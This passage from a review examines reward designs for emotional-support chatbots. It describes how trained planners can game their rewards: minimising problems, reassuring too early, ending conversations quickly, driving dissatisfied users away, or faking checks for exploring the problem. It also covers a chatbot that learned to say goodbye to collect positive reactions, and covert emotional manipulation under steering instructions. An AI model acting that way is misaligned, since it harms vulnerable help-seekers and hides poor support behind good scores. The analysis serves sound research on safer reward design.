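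Varying the criteria seems to matter more than varying the weights. On SentientBench, a test with simulated users whose mood changes during the conversation, the full method scored 91.4. It scored 64.2 when the three weights were always equal and 41.6 when the criteria were always the same.

Huang, Han and colleagues trained the rubric writer on about 1,500 example rubrics, based on ESConv and another dataset, and 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. Training reinforced rubrics that scored the reply people preferred higher. The reward based on these rubrics still contradicts human preference fairly often. On 166 new pairs, the rubrics scored the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time and the other reply higher 29.1% of the time, with ties in the rest.

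CARE replaces the rewards of two existing methods, RLVER and MICA. RLVER rewards the simulated user's final emotion score, while *MICA* (2026) combines immediate progress with gains later in the conversation. The table shows the SentientBench scores from three language model judges.

| Judge | RLVER | RLVER with CARE | MICA | MICA with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.5 | 91.4 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
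| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology also compared replies without knowing which system had written them. Leaving out ties, they chose RLVER with CARE 51.5% of the time, ordinary RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. They compared single replies, so the result can't show whether a whole conversation would end too soon.

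Two features of CARE should weaken the incentives discussed so far. The reward doesn't depend on the help-seeker's next message, so a minimising reply can't earn more just because a compliant character accepts it. Every training conversation lasts eight turns, so the planner gains nothing by finishing early. But Huang, Han and colleagues didn't test for either behaviour, and the model that scores replies would still have to detect minimisation.

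CARE may offer less protection against premature reassurance. Huang, Han and colleagues sorted ESConv's strategies under the three headings, placing reassurance and reflection of feelings under affective empathy and questions under cognitive empathy. After training, the rubrics gave affective empathy the most weight in early turns. Cognitive empathy overtook it only around turn eight, about where the training conversations end. Acknowledging feelings first is consistent with the research on advice. But unless a criterion distinguishes reassurance from acknowledgement, the rubrics could reward both "I'm sure it will work out" and "That sounds frightening" as affective empathy.

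CARE made the MICA chatbot ask more questions and the RLVER chatbot give less advice, which is somewhat encouraging. On a separate test of emotional intelligence, however, all three judges scored both CARE versions lower for warmth than ordinary MICA.

Huang, Han and colleagues also warn that an adaptive reward can make a chatbot "more persuasive as well as more supportive". The concern is reasonable, because a model that learns what a person needs to hear at a given moment could use that skill to influence them. They recommend monitoring for manipulation, over-reliance and advice beyond the system's competence.

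### Rewarding accuracy and confidence

Another way to avoid rewarding relief is to compare the chatbot's strategy with a human supporter's. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*. They first train a language model to imitate labelled conversations, then have it answer the same message ten times. They measure accuracy by $c$, the share of answers with the same strategy as the dataset, and variation by $e$, the entropy of the ten strategies.

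If at least one answer matches, the reward favours consistency. If none does, it favours variety, so that the model keeps looking for a better strategy. With eight strategies and entropy in bits, and leaving out a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward is:

$$r = \begin{cases} c + 1 - e/3 & \text{if } c > 0 \\ c + e/3 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the human supporter asked a question, a model that asks a question every time gets 2. One that asks a question in seven answers and offers reassurance in three gets about 1.41.

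The formula as printed can also favour confident mistakes. A model that asks one question and offers reassurance nine times scores 0.94, while a model that asks five questions and uses five other strategies once each scores 0.78, although it is right five times as often.

The table compares the method with imitation alone and with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct strategies. F1 measures agreement with the dataset's strategies, out of 100.

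| Training, with Qwen2.5-7B | ESConv: F1 | ESConv: bias | ExTES: F1 | ExTES: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 22.1 | 1.79 | 40.5 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 1.73 | 46.0 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy and confidence | 26.2 | 1.12 | 47.5 | 0.64 |

The new reward clearly reduced bias on ESConv but made almost no difference on ExTES, a larger dataset of support conversations. Three annotators compared 50 ESConv samples and found the new method's replies more satisfying than those from ordinary reinforcement learning in 41% of comparisons and less satisfying in 25%.

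An F1 score of 26 is still low, though a choice that differs from the dataset's isn't necessarily bad. The reward also treats the supporters' choices as correct, including any reassurance they offered too early. Zhou and colleagues didn't test for harmful replies. A minimising reply labelled as reassurance would count as correct wherever the human supporter had also chosen to reassure.

### Looking further ahead

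RLFF-ESC (2025) keeps the simulated help-seeker but uses it to simulate the conversation beyond the next reply. According to *EmoLLM* (2026), which uses the method for comparison, the reward depends on how that simulated conversation turns out. In principle, a reply that leaves someone upset now can earn a good reward if the conversation goes well afterwards.

This could help the woman whose sister has stopped answering her calls. A question about the argument may bring no immediate relief, but in the simulated continuation it might lead to a message she could send. PPDPP can already credit an early question for later success, but RLFF-ESC applies the idea to the wording of replies, which a planner doesn't control.

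Looking ahead doesn't correct an unrealistic simulator. If the simulated woman accepts that "sisters fall out all the time", she will probably still be calm three simulated turns later, so the minimising reply would seem to have a lasting benefit. *EmoLLM*'s short description doesn't show whether RLFF-ESC reduces minimising, premature reassurance or early endings in practice.

### Calibrating the simulator

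A longer simulated conversation also gives the simulator more chances to be wrong. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much this can matter:

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ are a chatbot's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, $H$ is the number of turns and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn. The error $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's replies differ from real ones at turn $i$. An early error counts more because it affects every later turn.

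Suppose the largest reward per turn is 1 and 5% of the simulated replies at every turn would have to change to match real people's, so $\delta_i$ is 0.1. The gap is then at most 0.3 over two turns and 3.6 over eight. The actual gaps could be much smaller, but these limits show why a method that rewards distant outcomes needs a better simulator than one that rewards the next reply.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues try to reduce the error by calibrating the simulator. They train a language model to reproduce the user's turns in existing conversations, then freeze it while the chatbot practises with it for up to seven rounds. They tested the method on maths tutoring and document editing, not emotional support. They scored the editing task with BLEU, which measures how closely the final document matches a reference text.

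| Chatbot's training | Maths accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Practice with an ordinary simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Practice with a calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The editing results show that practice with an ordinary simulator can leave a chatbot worse than no extra training. After practice with the calibrated simulator, the chatbot did better than with no extra training. The calibrated simulator's advantage in maths is less certain, because the ordinary simulator's results had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points over three runs.

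The simulator was calibrated on conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, was instructed to act like a user, although the paper describes calibration as matching real human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the user that the chatbot would later face. This gave the method an advantage it might not have with people.

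Another obstacle to applying these results to emotional support is that the reward in both tasks came from comparing the final answer or document with a correct version, so a simulated user's approval couldn't earn the reward by itself. When the reward depends on whether a simulated person feels better, there is no correct version to compare with.

Calibrating a simulator for emotional support would require conversations with real people, including people who received poor support. A simulator trained only on conversations with good support would have no examples of how people react to being belittled. The Reddit simulator was a step in this direction, although its data left out people who gave up after one reply. Realistic reactions seem to matter more than variety, since giving simulated help-seekers different personas didn't reduce planners' bias.

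### Learning from recorded conversations

A planner can learn from recorded conversations instead of live simulation. He, Liao and colleagues, who had earlier created DPDP, took this approach with LDPP in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024).

LDPP learns its strategies from supporter messages instead of using a written list. In the first stage of training, a small model compresses each message into a mixture of up to 24 numerical patterns, and a language model tries to reconstruct the message from that mixture and the earlier conversation. If it succeeds, the mixture has presumably captured what the supporter was doing. In the second stage, a planner learns to predict the mixture from the conversation so far, using only turns with a high enough reward. In the third stage, reinforcement learning gives more influence to supporter messages that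 led to better results than expected.

He and colleagues call this "simulation-free", but it still relies heavily on language models. LDPP's 10,717 training conversations come from ExTES, which Zhou and colleagues describe as generated with ChatGPT. ChatGPT also scores every recorded turn, and the tests use simulated help-seekers.

LDPP also ended conversations quickly. On ExTES, it succeeded in 90.3% of conversations and averaged 4.1 turns, compared with 55.8% and 8.2 turns for PPDPP. Without its reinforcement learning stage, LDPP succeeded in 62.3% of conversations and averaged 7.0 turns. If failed conversations count as the full ten turns, reinforcement learning shortened successful conversations from an average of about 5.2 turns to about 3.5.

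More efficient support could explain some of this, but the human comparison suggests LDPP skipped exploring the patient's problem. Three annotators compared it with an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same language model on 50 conversations. LDPP won 6% of comparisons and lost 32% on identifying the problem, but won 32% and lost 10% on suggestions. He et al. noticed that LDPP often made suggestions soon after patients introduced their problem, and they propose a reward that would encourage more thorough questions.

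The existing reward is a likely reason for the haste because, as in DPDP, it gives far less for making the patient feel better than for solving the problem. Removing the simulated help-seeker from training doesn't change this incentive. LDPP may also have learned to rush from ExTES.

*ESCRAG-R1* (2026) also uses recorded conversations, with a reward model that assesses the quality of each reply in context. This avoids rewarding relief reported by a compliant character. But a chatbot trained on fixed conversations never faces the consequences of its own mistakes, such as a help-seeker who goes quiet after a careless remark. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that for maths, this kind of training was less effective than live practice, while for editing, it was more effective than practice with a poor simulator.

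### Limiting the choice of strategies

Removing minimisation, confrontation and similar strategies from the list is sensible, but the language model can still word ordinary reassurance in a minimising way. This approach also can't be applied directly to LDPP, because LDPP's strategies have no names. He et al. say they want to make those strategies easier to explain.

Bans may also work poorly while the chatbot still has a goal that favours manipulation. *CogManip* (2026) tested language models with instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and with instructions to steer the user towards an option, keep the conversation going or increase the user's dependence. The second kind could push models from open manipulation towards more covert emotional control. The experiment changed instructions rather than training, but a planner rewarded for quick relief might similarly replace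 a banned strategy with a gentler-sounding one.

Developers could also penalise a planner for relying on a few strategies, for example by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. The patient in the earlier example reports relief six times in ten after reassurance and four times in ten after a question. With a bonus of 0.2 times the entropy (using natural logarithms), the planner's best mixture is about 73% reassurance and 27% questions, instead of reassurance every time.

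This bonus encourages variety whether or not it suits the person. It would be especially unhelpful if the list still contained harmful strategies. If a planner that used ESConv's eight strategies equally often began using the four harmful ones just as often, its entropy would rise from 3 bits to 3.58. It would earn a larger bonus, even though a third of its choices were harmful.

Clinicians can catch problems in wording that don't show up in a list of strategies. The professionals who watched peer supporters noticed premature advice and vague endings that the supporters had overlooked. Before release, clinicians could read the most successful simulated conversations and those in which the help-seeker calmed down unusually fast.

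A small review can miss rare harm. If 2% of conversations contain a seriously harmful reply, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. With 150 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%, assuming the clinicians recognise every harmful reply. The clinicians would also need to see conversations with the people most likely to receive harmful replies, because the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with most users. Removing harmful examples before training also has limits. In the same study, vetoes left borderline examples that a chatbot could still learn from.

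### An illustrative reward

The following reward is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It changes PPDPP's reward by removing the penalty for each turn, requiring evidence that the supporter explored the problem and adding a rating one week later. The follow-up rating $f$ runs from −1 to 1 and compares how the person feels then with how they felt before the conversation. If $v$ is the critic's average at the end, the basic score is:

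$$S = 0.3v + 0.7f$$

The planner receives $S$ if the supporter explored the problem. If the supporter skipped this step, the planner receives the lower of $S$ and 0, which removes any positive reward but keeps a negative one.

A separate model would recognize exploration only if the help-seeker added something important in answer to a question and the supporter used it later. In the invented example, what the woman admits about the quarrel would count, because the supporter uses it to help her write a message. *PEER* (2025) has a related step in which the model identifies the person's problem and the current stage of support before it chooses a strategy. But a planner could more easily fake its own analysis than an answer from the help-seeker.

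Removing the turn penalty would change little if the program still ended the conversation at the first sign of relief. The simulated help-seeker could instead decide when to leave, as in the simulated conversations of *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025).

The table applies both rewards to four versions of the conversation with the woman. All the scores are invented.

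| Conversation | Critic's average | Follow-up rating | PPDPP's reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising for one turn, after which she is still worried a week later | 0.65 | −0.2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Minimising for one turn, after which she says all is well a week later | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Exploring the quarrel and planning a message in three turns | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
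| The same, but also discussing a second worry, in six turns | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

PPDPP's reward is highest for the minimising reply, while the revised reward is highest for the longest conversation. The second row shows why exploration should be a condition rather than another term in the sum. Without the condition, the minimising reply would score 0.62, higher than the three-turn conversation.

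*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) recommends a similar condition, pursuing "love" reactions from users only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. In its experiment, a chatbot rewarded for replies that seemed likely to attract these reactions learned to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the strongest version of this reward, and the chatbot asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to give love reactions when they were finishing a conversation, so saying goodbye had become an easy way to earn the reward. This was a general chatbot, but the result shows that feedback from real people can also encourage early endings.

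The revised reward would create new problems. A planner could learn to pass the test for exploration without much understanding, by asking one stock question and repeating a detail from the answer. It might also question someone who had explained everything in the first message. With no penalty for extra turns, it could keep the conversation going long after the person had got what they needed.

The follow-up rating would be inflated if unhappy people didn't reply. Suppose six people rate their improvement at 0.5 and four would rate theirs at −0.5. The true average is 0.1, but the measured average is 0.5 if those four don't answer. A planner that drove dissatisfied people away could score higher than one that kept them talking. Counting every missing answer as a failure would be unfair to the planner, because some people who don't reply have just moved on.

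A delayed rating could also favour distraction or avoidance. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, followed simulated users for 40 further turns and introduced upsetting events along the way. Redirecting the user's attention raised their mood fastest. A planner could therefore learn to change the subject whenever the woman mentioned her sister. She might feel better a week later because she had stopped thinking about the quarrel, even though the two still weren't speaking.

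A follow-up of "I still feel fine" from the same simulated help-seeker would add little evidence, because a character that is easy to reassure today would probably still be easy to reassure next week. Ratings from real people would be more useful but much slower to collect. They would also be noisy, since the woman's rating might depend mostly on whether her sister rang.
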